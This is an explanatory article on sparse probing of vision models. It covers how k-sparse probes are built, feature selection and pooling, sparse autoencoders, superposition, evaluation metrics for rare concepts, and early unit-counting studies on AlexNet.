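# Sparse Probing for Transferable Concept Features in Vision Models

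## What is a sparse probe, and what does it look for in a vision model?

A probe is a simple classifier that uses a trained neural network's internal activations to predict a labelled property of the network's input. Researchers train only the classifier and leave the network's weights unchanged. A sparse probe can use only a few of those activations. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a study of language models, defines a k-sparse probe as a linear classifier with at most k non-zero coefficients. In vision work, the property is a concept, meaning something people can recognise and label in images, such as an object (golden retriever), a part (muzzle), a texture (striped) or a scene (kitchen).

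"Striped" makes a convenient example. Take a few thousand photographs, some of them with the label "striped", pass each one through a frozen image model, and record the d numbers h₁, …, h_d that one of its layers computes. A linear probe forms the score

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

and answers "striped" when s passes a threshold. With k = 1 only one of the weights may differ from zero. With k = 5 five of them may, and with k = d there is no restriction.

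If a one-feature probe separates striped from unstriped images, a single feature tracks stripes closely, and a person can inspect it by looking at the images that activate it most. If one feature does poorly and five do well, the information is probably spread across several features, which might respond separately to zebras, shirts and window blinds, or might each track stripes only in part. If only the unrestricted probe does well, some weighted sum of features tracks stripes, but a short list of features is not enough to recover it. If that probe also fails, the layer may lack the information or hold it in a form that no weighted sum recovers. The best fit to the training images cannot get worse as k, the number of features allowed, grows, because a five-feature probe can set four of its weights to zero. The useful result is therefore how small k can be when the score levels off.

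*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested one-feature and five-feature probes on a public collection of photographs in 47 texture categories, including "striped". A common type of sparse autoencoder (explained below) had learned the features from the image model DINOv2. The paper scored the probes by the area under the precision-recall curve, on which a perfect ordering of the images gets 1 and a random one gets about 0.02 here. The average score was 0.52 with one feature and 0.69 with five. These averages do not show how well the probes detect stripes in particular, but they suggest that for a typical texture, one feature captures much of what distinguishes it and four more add something substantial.

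### Where the activations come from

Convolutional networks, such as AlexNet and ResNet, slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a channel, a grid of numbers with one entry for each location. To reduce a channel to one number per image, researchers usually take the average or maximum over the grid.

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, its patch token. It adds another vector, the class token, which belongs to no patch and gathers information from the whole image. Each block of the network first mixes information between tokens (attention), then passes each token separately through a small network, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The block adds its results to the token's existing vector, and this running sum is the residual stream. Choi and colleagues used two vision models in their experiments, both with 12 blocks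 and vectors of 768 numbers. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the model with 16-pixel patches has 196 patch tokens, and the one with 14-pixel patches has 256.

The question "does the model encode stripes?" becomes precise only after someone chooses a layer and decides whether to use the class token or some summary of the patches. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) take the maximum over patches for each learned feature. A striped tie in one corner can then count as much as a striped wall, whereas the class token may not retain the tie.

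The two models were also trained differently. OpenAI trained CLIP on images with their captions. One encoder turns the image into a vector, another turns the caption into a vector, and training moves the vectors of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. Meta trained DINOv2 on images without captions. One copy of the network receives some views of an image, with certain patches hidden, and learns to reproduce the output that a second copy computes from the same image. The second copy's weights are a slow-moving average of the first's. This is called self-supervision because the training signal comes from the images themselves. Neither model learned from a fixed list of categories, so whatever represents stripes inside them arose as a by-product of another task.

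### Units, directions and the role of the nonlinearity

A unit is one coordinate of the network's activations, either a neuron or a convolutional channel. A direction is any fixed set of weights over the units, for instance 0.6 times one unit plus 0.8 times another. Every unit is a direction, but most directions mix many units. An unrestricted linear probe can pick out any direction, while a sparse probe can pick out only those that involve a handful of units.

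In some layers, there is no reason to expect individual coordinates to be meaningful. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument for word embeddings. If we multiply the activations by any invertible matrix M and the weights that read them by M⁻¹, the two changes cancel and the model's outputs stay the same, but every coordinate now means something different. The coordinates that training produced are therefore only one of many equivalent choices.

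An elementwise nonlinearity removes most of that freedom. ReLU, the standard example, replaces each negative coordinate with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) show in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* that the only invertible linear maps that another linear map can undo after ReLU are those that reorder the units and rescale them by positive amounts. Neither operation mixes units together. Elhage and colleagues call such coordinates a privileged basis. It encourages the network to align concepts with individual units but doesn't guarantee that it will.

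*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared the regions where each unit fires most strongly with human-labelled regions for a large vocabulary of concepts, and counted the distinct concepts that at least one unit detected. Randomly rotating the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer reduced this count by 80%, although the rotated layer held exactly the same information and a matching change to the next layer would have left the network's predictions unchanged. Godfrey and colleagues repeated the experiment on a ResNet-50 and again saw interpretable units disappear under rotation. Rotation made no such difference in a version of the ResNet-50 without the ReLU at the end of each block, and it increased the number of interpretable units in ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that also lacks this ReLU. Both networks without the ReLU had far fewer interpretable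 units before rotation. These results are fairly good evidence that the nonlinearity, rather than something about images, makes single units worth inspecting.

The result is also relevant to transformers. The neurons inside an MLP come straight after an elementwise nonlinearity, so it makes sense to try a one-unit probe on them. The residual stream has no such nonlinearity, and there is little reason to expect its 768 coordinates to match concepts one by one, apart from what Gurnee and colleagues call "optimization quirks". If a one-unit probe for "striped" fails there, that is almost no evidence about whether a single direction for stripes exists.

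### Superposition

Even where the basis is privileged, many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, such as car fronts and cat faces. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more concepts than it has units by representing them as overlapping directions. Unlike polysemanticity, which describes a single unit, superposition describes the whole layer. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats superposition as a possible cause of some polysemantic units, and notes that in toy models it can also produce units with a single meaning.

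Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism with a toy model, a tiny network trained to store five input properties of varying importance in two dimensions. When all five were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% absence, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

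Arranging five properties as a pentagon makes them interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so when one property is fully present, each neighbour appears to be about a third present. As long as properties rarely occur together, the network can filter out most of this interference with a nonlinearity. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a high-dimensional space can fit far more properties with little interference. It is uncertain how much of this applies to large vision models, and Elhage and colleagues express the same uncertainty about real networks in general. But most concepts, such as stripes, are absent from most photographs, and superposition is useful when concepts are rare in this way.

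A sparse probe may need dozens of units to detect a concept in superposition, even if the concept has its own direction, because that direction does not align with any single unit.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an attempt to find better coordinates. It is a second, small network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first from a long code in which few entries are active. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, give the basic form. From an activation vector x with d entries, the encoder computes a code z with n entries, and the decoder computes a reconstruction x̂:

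z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training minimises the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds up the absolute values of the code's entries, and the constant λ sets how heavily large codes count against the SAE. Each entry of z is a latent. Each column of W_dec is an atom, the direction in the original activation space that its latent contributes when it is active, and the full set of atoms is the dictionary. The word *feature* covers both units and latents, in other words anything that a probe may read. (Several of the papers cited here use it for the property of the image instead.)

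The sparsity penalty gives the latents preferred coordinates, which the residual stream lacks. Rotating a code of (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives roughly (0.71, 0.71), which has the same length but a penalty of 1.41 instead of 1. The training objective therefore favours coordinates in which each activation needs few nonzero entries.

An SAE's expansion factor is n divided by d, and its L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. The largest dictionaries of Choi and colleagues have an expansion factor of 16, which gives 12,288 latents for 768 activations. Their L0 is about 128, so roughly 1% of the latents are active at a time. Other designs replace the penalty with a different rule. For example, a TopK autoencoder keeps only the K largest latents for each input. This K is unrelated to the k of a k-sparse probe, which is the number of features the classifier may use.

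Latents are optimized for faithful reconstruction from few entries, not for matching people's ideas about images, so a latent may not correspond to a human concept. Chiaburu and colleagues argue that a large, sparse and nearly perpendicular dictionary is at most a necessary condition for human-interpretable latents. In their experiments, the established interpretability metrics did not correlate with one another or with a score that they had checked against human judgements. Labelled images are one way to connect latents to human concepts. A sparse probe uses them to measure how well one latent, or a set of five, predicts a label that people chose.

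### Present, concentrated, used

A probe's score can support, or appear to support, three different claims about a model.

The weakest claim a probe can support is that information about the concept is present in the activations. The natural tool for testing this is a probe that reads every unit or latent. Olson and colleagues trained linear classifiers to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection. The classifier was right 83.23% of the time on DINOv2's class token and 83.84% of the time on the SAE code of the same token. For a ResNet, accuracy fell from 80.14% on the original activations to 78.28% on the SAE code. The differences are small, and the experimenters suspect that more careful tuning might raise the scores on the original activations, but the figures show that most of the class information is kept in the move from units to latents. A sparse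 probe can also show that information is present, since a concept that five features predict on new images must leave some trace in the layer, but its failure does not show that the information is absent.

The second claim, which sparse probes are designed to test, is that the information is concentrated in a few features. Choi and colleagues use them for this purpose, reasoning that a representation is easier to inspect when a few latents hold the relevant information. Concentration depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the AlexNet layer removed no information about any concept, but it eliminated most of the layer's concept detectors. A claim such as "CLIP has a compact representation of stripes" therefore needs to specify the layer and whether the features are units or the latents of a particular SAE.

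The third claim, that the model uses the information, is causal. Suppose that moving along one direction in the last layer's input changes no output. A probe could read stripes from that direction with perfect accuracy, even though erasing it would not change the model's predictions. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects to network dissection on these grounds, arguing that a match between a unit and a concept does not show whether removing the unit would affect how the network handles the concept. It calls for ablation, in which researchers switch the unit off and observe what changes.

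Gurnee and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that a probe with very few weights has too little capacity to memorise accidental correlations, so its success is a more reliable sign that the model represents the concept explicitly and uses it downstream. This argument has some merit, because if one feature tracks stripes, a neuron in the next layer can pick up the signal in a single step, which makes the feature a good candidate for use. But a sparse probe never alters the model, so it cannot show whether later layers use the signal or ignore it. It gives direct evidence that the information is present and concentrated in a few features. Showing that the model uses the information requires intervening on those features.

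## How is a sparse probe built and scored?

To build a sparse probe for "striped", a researcher chooses a layer of the frozen model, collects images with and without stripes, and reduces each image to one value per feature. A selection rule then picks k features using the training images, and a logistic regression learns weights for those k. Finally, the researcher scores the probe on images not used in any earlier step. Gurnee and colleagues developed this procedure on the MLP neurons of seven language models, where they probed for more than 100 properties of text. It carries over to vision with little change, apart from the handling of patches.

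### Layer and pooling

The layer that represents a concept with the fewest features is hard to guess. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes at every layer and reported the best one for each property. Choi and colleagues probed only the penultimate layer of CLIP and DINOv2. This takes less compute, but a concept that needs many features at that layer might need only one a few blocks earlier.

In a vision transformer with 196 patches, each feature has 196 values per image, while the label "striped" applies to the whole photograph. Researchers therefore pool the values into one by taking their mean or maximum, as they do with convolutional channels. If a feature has the value 10 on the four patches that cover a striped tie and 0 elsewhere, its mean is about 0.2. In a photograph without stripes, the same feature has the value 0.3 on every patch, so its mean is 0.3 and this photograph ranks above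 the striped one. Ranking by the maximum correctly puts the striped photograph first, with 10 against 0.3.

One stray patch is enough to raise the maximum. If a feature misfires strongly on 1% of patches, and the misfires are independent, then 86% of unstriped images contain at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁹⁶). Real misfires probably cluster in neighbouring patches, which would lower that figure, but the risk still grows with the number of patches. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025), a tool for finding biases in image datasets, averages each latent over all the patches and the class token, while Chiaburu and colleagues take the maximum over patches. The mean suits concepts that fill the frame, such as a kitchen, and the maximum suits small objects.

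The choice between mean and max pooling also affects units and latents differently. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so a linear probe can compute a direction's average value from mean-pooled units. It can't compute a direction's maximum from max-pooled units, because different units may peak in different parts of the image, and a weighted sum of those peaks doesn't describe any single patch. This matters most in the residual stream, where single coordinates have little meaning. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in language models. When both kinds of probe used only the last token of a text, SAE probes beat the baseline probes on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each latent's maximum over all tokens raised the SAE win rate to 19.6%. Taking the maximum of each raw coordinate worked poorly for the baseline,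 but pooling with a learned weight for each token suited it better. The SAE win rate then fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent advantage came from comparing a pooled probe with an unpooled one.

Both kinds of pooling discard location. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out that an image-level label cannot show whether a feature fires on the object or on its surroundings. It instead scores features patch by patch, using COCO-Stuff, a collection of about 118,000 photographs with outlines for 171 kinds of object and background. Few concepts have labels this detailed, so most vision probes use one label per image.

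### Choosing the negatives

What a successful probe shows depends at least as much on the negative examples as on the positive ones. Suppose a probe for "golden retriever" uses a feature that fires on 95% of dogs of any breed and on 1% of cars. If the test set contains 100 photographs of golden retrievers and 100 of cars, the feature fires on 95 of the retrievers and one of the cars, so it seems to detect golden retrievers very well. If the cars are replaced with 100 dogs of other breeds, the feature fires on 95 of those too, which makes it no better than guessing.

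Gurnee and colleagues make the same point about politicians. Probing cannot distinguish a feature for politicians from one for political content in general if every example is a person's name, or from one for people if the negatives are random words. They recommend choosing negatives that separate the concept from its likely correlates, and their datasets for two-word phrases such as "social security" are a good example to follow. Each has 2,000 passages that end in the phrase, 4,000 in which something else follows the first word, and 4,000 in which something else precedes the second, so a feature that responds only to "security" will produce many false positives. A comparable set for golden retrievers would include other breeds, other animals with golden fur, and lawns and living rooms without a dog.

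Backgrounds need the same care. According to Choi and Lim, about 75% of the ImageNet images labeled "leatherback sea turtle" show a beach, and only 15% were taken underwater. A beach feature would therefore fire on roughly three quarters of the positives. If few of the negatives show beaches, it could score fairly well as a turtle feature. Adding photographs of beaches without turtles to the negatives would show that it detects beaches instead.

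Many vision evaluations use a simpler scheme called one-versus-rest, in which the images of every other category serve as negatives. Choi and colleagues use it, selecting features from 50 training images per category and keeping all available negatives for the evaluation. The scheme needs no extra labels, but the mix of easy and hard negatives depends on which categories the dataset includes. For example, a golden retriever probe has some difficult negatives in ImageNet, which includes many dog breeds, but would have none in a dataset with a single dog category.

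### The search for k features

Let hᵢ be the list of pooled feature values for training image i, and let yᵢ be +1 if the image shows the concept and −1 if it doesn't. The best k-sparse logistic probe solves

minimise over w and b: (1/N) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b)))

subject to ‖w‖₀ ≤ k,

where N is the number of training images and ‖w‖₀ is the number of non-zero weights. The loss for an image is close to zero when its score is far on the correct side of zero, and it grows steadily as the score moves to the wrong side.

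Without the sparsity constraint, this is an ordinary logistic regression. The loss is convex, so a solver can follow the slope downhill without getting stuck in a poor local minimum. With the constraint, the solver must also choose a subset of features, and it can't move from one subset to another by following a slope. For k = 1, the researcher can try every feature. For k = 5, there are about 2.2 trillion subsets of 768 units and about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ subsets of 12,288 latents. The general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. *A Negative Result on Gradient Matching for Selective Backprop* (2023), a paper about speeding up neural network training, notes that the equivalent problem with squared error is also NP-hard, so the difficulty isn't specific to the logistic loss.

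Researchers use either fast selection rules that may miss the best subset or exact methods on a much smaller pool of candidates.

The **difference of class means** rule subtracts each feature's average value on the negative examples from its average on the positive ones, takes the absolute value, and keeps the k features with the largest results. It needs only one pass through the data. Its main weakness is that it depends on scale, so a feature with values up to 100 can outrank a cleaner one with values up to 1. Choi and colleagues correct for this by first dividing each latent by its average non-zero activation. Without the absolute value, the rule would ignore features whose values fall when the concept appears. Gurnee and colleagues include the absolute value in their main description but omit it from the formula in their appendix, so anyone repeating the method should check which version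 the code uses. Gurnee and colleagues also tested a related rule, the F-statistic, which compares the variation between the two classes with the variation within them, and got almost identical results.

**Mutual information.** This measures how much a feature's value reduces uncertainty about the label:

I(hⱼ; y) = H(y) − H(y | hⱼ),

where H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. If half the images are striped, H(y) is one bit, a perfect feature has a mutual information of one bit and an irrelevant feature has zero. The rule can find relationships that the means miss. For example, a feature might take middling values on striped images and either very low or very high values on the rest, with the same average in both classes. But a one-feature linear probe has only a single threshold, so it can't make good use of such a feature. Mutual information can therefore rank a feature highly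 when the probe has little use for it.

**L1-penalised weights.** The researcher trains a logistic regression on all the features at once, adding λ Σⱼ|wⱼ| to the loss. This penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, and the researcher keeps the k features with the largest remaining weights. Because the weights are fitted together, a feature that mostly repeats information from another tends to receive little weight.

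**Adaptive thresholding.** The researcher trains a probe on a large set of features, keeps the features with the largest weights, retrains on those, and repeats with smaller and smaller sets. Each round combines the L1 penalty with an L2 penalty, which sums the squared weights. Retraining lets the weights adjust after each cut, so a feature can become more important once a similar one is removed. One run also produces a probe at each size. Gurnee and colleagues used this method to go from 256 neurons down to one.

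**Optimal sparse probing** can prove that it has found the best subset. For any subset, finding the best weights is easy and yields a loss. A cutting-plane algorithm uses that loss and its slope to calculate a lower bound on the loss of every other subset. It then tries the subset with the lowest bound, updates the bounds, and repeats. Once the lowest remaining bound is no lower than the best loss found so far, no untried subset can do better, so the algorithm can stop after trying only a small fraction of the subsets.

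Gurnee and colleagues ran this search on only the 50 neurons with the largest mean differences, which leaves about 2.1 million subsets of five. They stopped it after 60 seconds, a limit it often reached for larger k. The search also minimises a different loss, the hinge loss of a support vector machine, with an L2 penalty that often has to be quite strong for the search to finish. Even a completed search proves only that the subset is best for that loss, on those training examples, among those 50 candidates.

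Gurnee and colleagues compared all the rules except adaptive thresholding on their language models. The figures are averages over models and properties, using the best layer for each. F1 is a score between 0 and 1 that penalizes both missed positives and false alarms.

| Selection rule | F1 at k = 1 | F1 at k = 5 | F1 at k = 8 | Runtime (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.712 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
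| Difference of means | 0.832 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| L1-penalised weights | 0.818 | 0.890 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The simplest rule does about as well as any other at k = 1 and is less than two points behind at k = 8, so it is a sensible default. Gurnee and colleagues recommend it when speed matters, adaptive thresholding for a wide range of k, and optimal sparse probing when a formal guarantee is worth the computing time. Random neurons do surprisingly well, partly because the researchers first narrowed each layer to the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean differences. A rise in score from one feature to eight is therefore not very informative unless the graph also shows the score for eight random features.

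After selection, Gurnee and colleagues fit a new logistic regression on only the k chosen features. The earlier weights, which the L1 penalty had shrunk, served only to rank the features. For k = 1, Choi and colleagues skip this step and use the latent's activation directly as the score. This usually doesn't affect a metric that depends only on the order of the images, because multiplying every score by the same positive weight preserves that order. It does matter when the selected latent is less active on positive images than on negative ones. A fitted probe would give that latent a negative weight, but without one, the raw activation ranks the images backwards.

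### Redundant features

The two best single features are often not the best pair. Suppose there are 100 positive images and three features that never fire on negatives. Feature A fires on 60 of the positives. B fires on 55, including 50 of A's 60. C fires on 35, none of them shared with A. If firing counts as 1 and silence as 0, the differences of means are 0.60, 0.55 and 0.35, so the rule picks A and B. Together they cover 60 + 55 − 50 = 65 positives, while A and C cover 95. A probe that answers "yes" when either feature fires would have an F1 of 0.79 with A and B and 0.97 with A and C.

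Any rule that scores features one at a time, including mutual information, can make this mistake. Orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy search described in *A Negative Result on Gradient Matching for Selective Backprop*, does better in this case. At each step, it adds the feature that best matches the error left by the current selection, then refits all the weights. Once it has selected A, 40 positives remain. B would add five of them and C would add 35, so it selects C.

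Greedy search can also miss the best set of features because it never reconsiders its first choice. Suppose D fires on 50 of the positives, E fires on the other 50, and A fires on 30 from each half. A greedy search starts with A because it covers the most, and adding D or E brings the total to 80. D and E together would have covered all 100. An exact search would find that pair, and a rule that weighs all the features jointly, such as the L1 penalty, has a reasonable chance of finding it. In the comparison above, the L1 rule is the weakest of the real selection rules at k = 1 and the strongest at k = 8. We would expect this if redundancy hurts the probe more as k grows, though Gurnee and colleagues did not test this explanation.

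Redundancy also means that a probe may leave out features that respond to the concept. The better probe in the first example leaves out B, even though B fires on more than half of the positives. Gurnee and colleagues warn that searching for the sparsest classifier can miss important neurons in this way. They suggest iterative pruning, which removes the selected features and repeats the search to see which features replace them.

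### Why the test images must stay out of the selection

Suppose a dictionary has 12,288 latents, none related to stripes, and each fires on a random half of all images, independently of the others. On a test set of 50 striped and 50 unstriped images, a typical latent will classify about 50 correctly, with a standard deviation of five, but the best latent will usually classify about 69 correctly. A researcher who chooses that latent by its test score and then reports the same score will claim 69% accuracy for a feature that would get 50% on new images.

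The error grows with the number of candidates. With 768 units instead of 12,288 latents, the luckiest would get about 65 right, so selecting on the test images would make the SAE look about four points better than the units when both are worthless. Real features are correlated, which reduces the effective number of candidates, but the bias still favours the larger pool. Selecting on training images can still produce lucky picks, particularly with only 50 positives, but evaluating on the test images can then reveal them.

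Choosing the layer, the type of pooling, the value of k, the strength of any penalty or the SAE can inflate the score in the same way. Researchers usually avoid this by making these choices on a third group of images, the validation set, before they look at the test set. Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to choose between whole methods. For each of 113 text datasets, they reported the test score of the method with the best validation score, first with only baseline methods available and then with SAE probes added. An SAE probe was chosen for 14 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. They point out that training probes on many SAEs and keeping the one with the best test score could have made SAE probes seem to help. Gurnee and colleagues are a little less strict, since they report the highest held-out score across layers. The inflation is probably small, because choosing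 among 6 to 32 layers per model gives far fewer chances for a lucky result than choosing among thousands of neurons.

### Scoring a rare concept

ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images in 1,000 classes, so a one-versus-rest test for a single class has 50 positives and 49,950 negatives. Suppose a feature fires on 90% of the positives and 1% of the negatives, and the probe predicts the class whenever the feature fires. The probe then correctly identifies 45 of the 50 positives but also produces about 500 false positives.

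Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of positives that the probe finds. If π is the share of positives in the dataset, r is the recall and f is the share of negatives on which the feature fires, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

The feature's precision is about 8% when π = 0.001 and about 99% on a balanced set, where π = 0.5. Its true and false positive rates are the same in both cases, and only the proportion of images that contain the concept differs.

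| Measure | 50 positives, 49,950 negatives | Equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 8% | 99% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 94.5% |
| F1 | 0.15 | 0.94 |
| AUROC | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| AUPRC | 0.07 | 0.94 |

Accuracy is the least useful of these metrics for rare concepts. On the unbalanced set, a classifier that always answers "no" would be right 99.9% of the time, more often than the feature, without finding any examples of the concept. F1 avoids this problem because it ignores correct "no" answers. It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low whenever precision or recall is low.

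Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 depend on the score threshold for classifying an image as positive. AUROC and AUPRC use only the probe's ranking of the images. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC doesn't depend on how rare the concept is, so it is useful for comparing datasets with different proportions of positives. However, it doesn't show how many positive predictions are wrong. The feature has an AUROC of 0.945 even though more than nine in ten of the images it flags are false positives. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, does reflect these false positives because it averages precision over levels of recall.

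AUPRC is hard to interpret alone because its chance level is roughly the share of positives. When chance is 0.001, a score as low as 0.07 is still about 70 times better than guessing. Choi and colleagues report AUPRC because their tasks are so unbalanced, and they average it over six datasets. Chance ranges from 0.001 on ImageNet to an average of about 0.14 on a set of faces with seven emotions, so equal scores on these two datasets would not mean equally good probes. It seems best to report AUPRC alongside its chance level and AUROC.

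Rarity also affects how the probe is fitted. Only about 8% of the images on which the example feature fires are positives. A logistic regression trained on the unbalanced data would estimate a probability of about 8% whenever the feature fires, which is below the usual threshold of 50%, so it would find no positives. Gurnee and colleagues therefore weight the classes so that positives and negatives count equally in the loss. This raises the estimate to about 99%, and the probe classifies an image as positive when the feature fires. It also produces more false alarms, since extra weight on the positives favours recall over precision.

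### What precision and recall suggest about breadth

High recall with low precision often means a feature is broader than the label. When tested for "golden retriever", the dog feature described earlier fires on nearly all golden retrievers, but also on every other breed. High precision with low recall suggests a feature is narrower than the label, such as one that responds only to golden retriever puppies.

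A broad feature can be hard to spot in a one-versus-rest test. If 12% of the negatives are dogs of other breeds, roughly the proportion in ImageNet, a general dog feature has an AUROC of about 0.91 for "golden retriever", although it does not distinguish golden retrievers from poodles. Its precision is below 1%, but a researcher who saw only the AUROC might report it as a golden retriever feature.

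Low precision can also mean that the feature is polysemantic. All the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found for two-word phrases had higher recall than precision, and on a wider range of text they fired on many unrelated phrases. Precision and recall alone don't show whether a feature is broad or polysemantic. Looking at the false positives usually does, since a broad feature's false positives resemble the concept and a polysemantic feature's include unrelated inputs.

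A high score on both measures is reassuring only if the negatives include enough of the likely mistakes. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the rest were section headings, which were too rare among the randomly chosen negatives to affect the score much. For a vision feature, it is worth collecting the images that activate it most from a large unlabelled set, where a rare second meaning is more likely to appear.

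### Reading the score against k

Researchers usually plot held-out score against k, alongside the score of a dense probe that can use every feature. If the dense probe scores 0.95 and a single feature scores 0.93, the other features add little. If the dense probe scores poorly, a low score at k = 1 is not evidence about how concentrated the linear information is, because there may be little of it in the first place.

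For SAE latents, two dense probes are useful. One is trained on all the latents and shows how much a sparse probe could gain from using more of them. The other is trained on the original activations and shows whether the SAE lost any useful information. Both need a penalty on their weights and a test on new images, because with 100 training images and 768 units, some set of weights will almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. For the same reason, a sparse probe's held-out score can fall as k grows.

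Accuracy sometimes keeps rising until k is large. When Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that distinguish true from false factual statements, small sets did poorly, and accuracy kept improving until about k = 1,024, where it reached 90%. They suspect that the large probe was detecting a general reaction to unexpected words rather than a representation of truth. A late rise can mean that the probe is combining many weak signals into something that no feature represents by itself.

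A curve that starts low and climbs quickly is harder to interpret. The concept may be in superposition, or it may be a union of narrower features, such as one for each type of dog. Gurnee and colleagues suggest checking which features are active together. In a union, a photograph of a poodle activates only the poodle feature, whereas in superposition several features respond to the same dog. This check fails when the concept is an intersection. A model might represent "striped red tie" with separate features for stripes, redness and ties, which are all active on every positive example. A one-feature probe would do badly and a three-feature probe would do well, just as in superposition, even though each feature has a single clear meaning.

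## How many of a network's own units does a visual concept need?

A typical object category needs a few dozen units in AlexNet, the network used in most of the early work. Only a few categories, such as people and cats, have anything close to a dedicated unit. This evidence comes from studies published between 2014 and 2018, before "sparse probing" was a common name for the method. The exact counts differ because the studies used different tasks and scores.

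### The search for grandmother cells

Some neuroscientists have proposed that the brain contains "grandmother cells", neurons that respond only to something very specific, such as the face of one's grandmother. Early visualizations of image networks suggested that these networks might consist mainly of similar units. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, objected that visualizations show only the images that activate a unit most. A unit whose top ten images all show cats may still ignore most other cats. They proposed a stricter test, in which a cat cell must have both high recall (it fires strongly on all cats) and high precision (it fires strongly on nothing else).

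They applied the test to AlexNet's last convolutional layer, conv-5, which has 256 units (they call them filters), and took each unit's maximum activation over its 6 by 6 grid. The images were crops of the labelled objects in PASCAL VOC 2007, a photograph dataset with 20 object classes. Cropping removes most of the background, so a unit that detects grass is unlikely to be mistaken for one that detects cows. They scored each unit by average precision, an estimate of AUPRC. They found units resembling grandmother cells for only a few classes, including bicycles, people, cars and cats. For most of the other classes, precision dropped sharply even at modest recall.

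To count how many units each class needs, they trained a linear classifier on all 256 units, ranked the units by the size of their weights, and retrained on the top k for 17 values of k. For a selection of classes, the table shows the smallest k that reached 50% and the smallest that reached 90% of the score with all 256 units.

| Class | Units for 50% of the full score | Units for 90% of the full score |
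|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Dog | 2 | 30 |
| Car | 3 | 30 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 35 |
| Horse | 10 | 45 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 |

Across all 20 classes, the median number of units required is 10 to reach half the score and 40 to reach 90% of it. So about 10 units are usually enough for a rough detector, but a good one takes a sizeable part of the layer.

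These counts are approximate. Ranking by weight can miss a better subset, so a smaller set might do as well. The tested sizes also jump from 50 to 80 units, so the bird class may need only 51. People are by far the most common class in PASCAL, which raises that class's chance level of average precision and probably makes "person" look more concentrated than it is.

The number of units needed also depends on the layer and the training task. Agrawal and colleagues repeated the experiment on fc-7, the layer just before the output. In a network trained only on ImageNet, the median class needed 36 units to reach 90% of the full score. After further training on the PASCAL classes, it needed seven or eight, and a single unit reached half the full score for 18 of the 20 classes. The same training barely changed the median at conv-5, which went from 40 to 35. The output layer computes its class scores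 directly from fc-7, so we would expect training on a list of classes to concentrate those classes there. A low count near the output may therefore reflect the training labels more than how the network represents objects in general.

### Matching single units to labelled regions

Bau and colleagues looked for a concept that matched each unit. To do this, they assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, ranging from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most labels mark the exact region the concept occupies.

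For each unit, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations in the dataset. The locations above the threshold form the unit's active region, which they compared with the labelled region for every concept using intersection over union:

IoU = (area in both regions) / (area in at least one region).

The IoU was the total area of intersection across the whole dataset divided by the total area of union. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if their IoU was above 0.04, and a unit that passed for several concepts was assigned only the one with the highest IoU.

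An IoU threshold of 0.04 is fairly low. Suppose dogs cover 2% of all locations. A unit whose active region lies entirely on dogs would have an IoU of 0.25, because it covers only a quarter of the dog area. A unit that fires at random would have an IoU of about 0.004. A unit with an IoU of exactly 0.04 has about 19% of its active region on dogs and covers about 5% of the dog area. It responds to dogs far more than chance would predict, but most of its active region lies elsewhere. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

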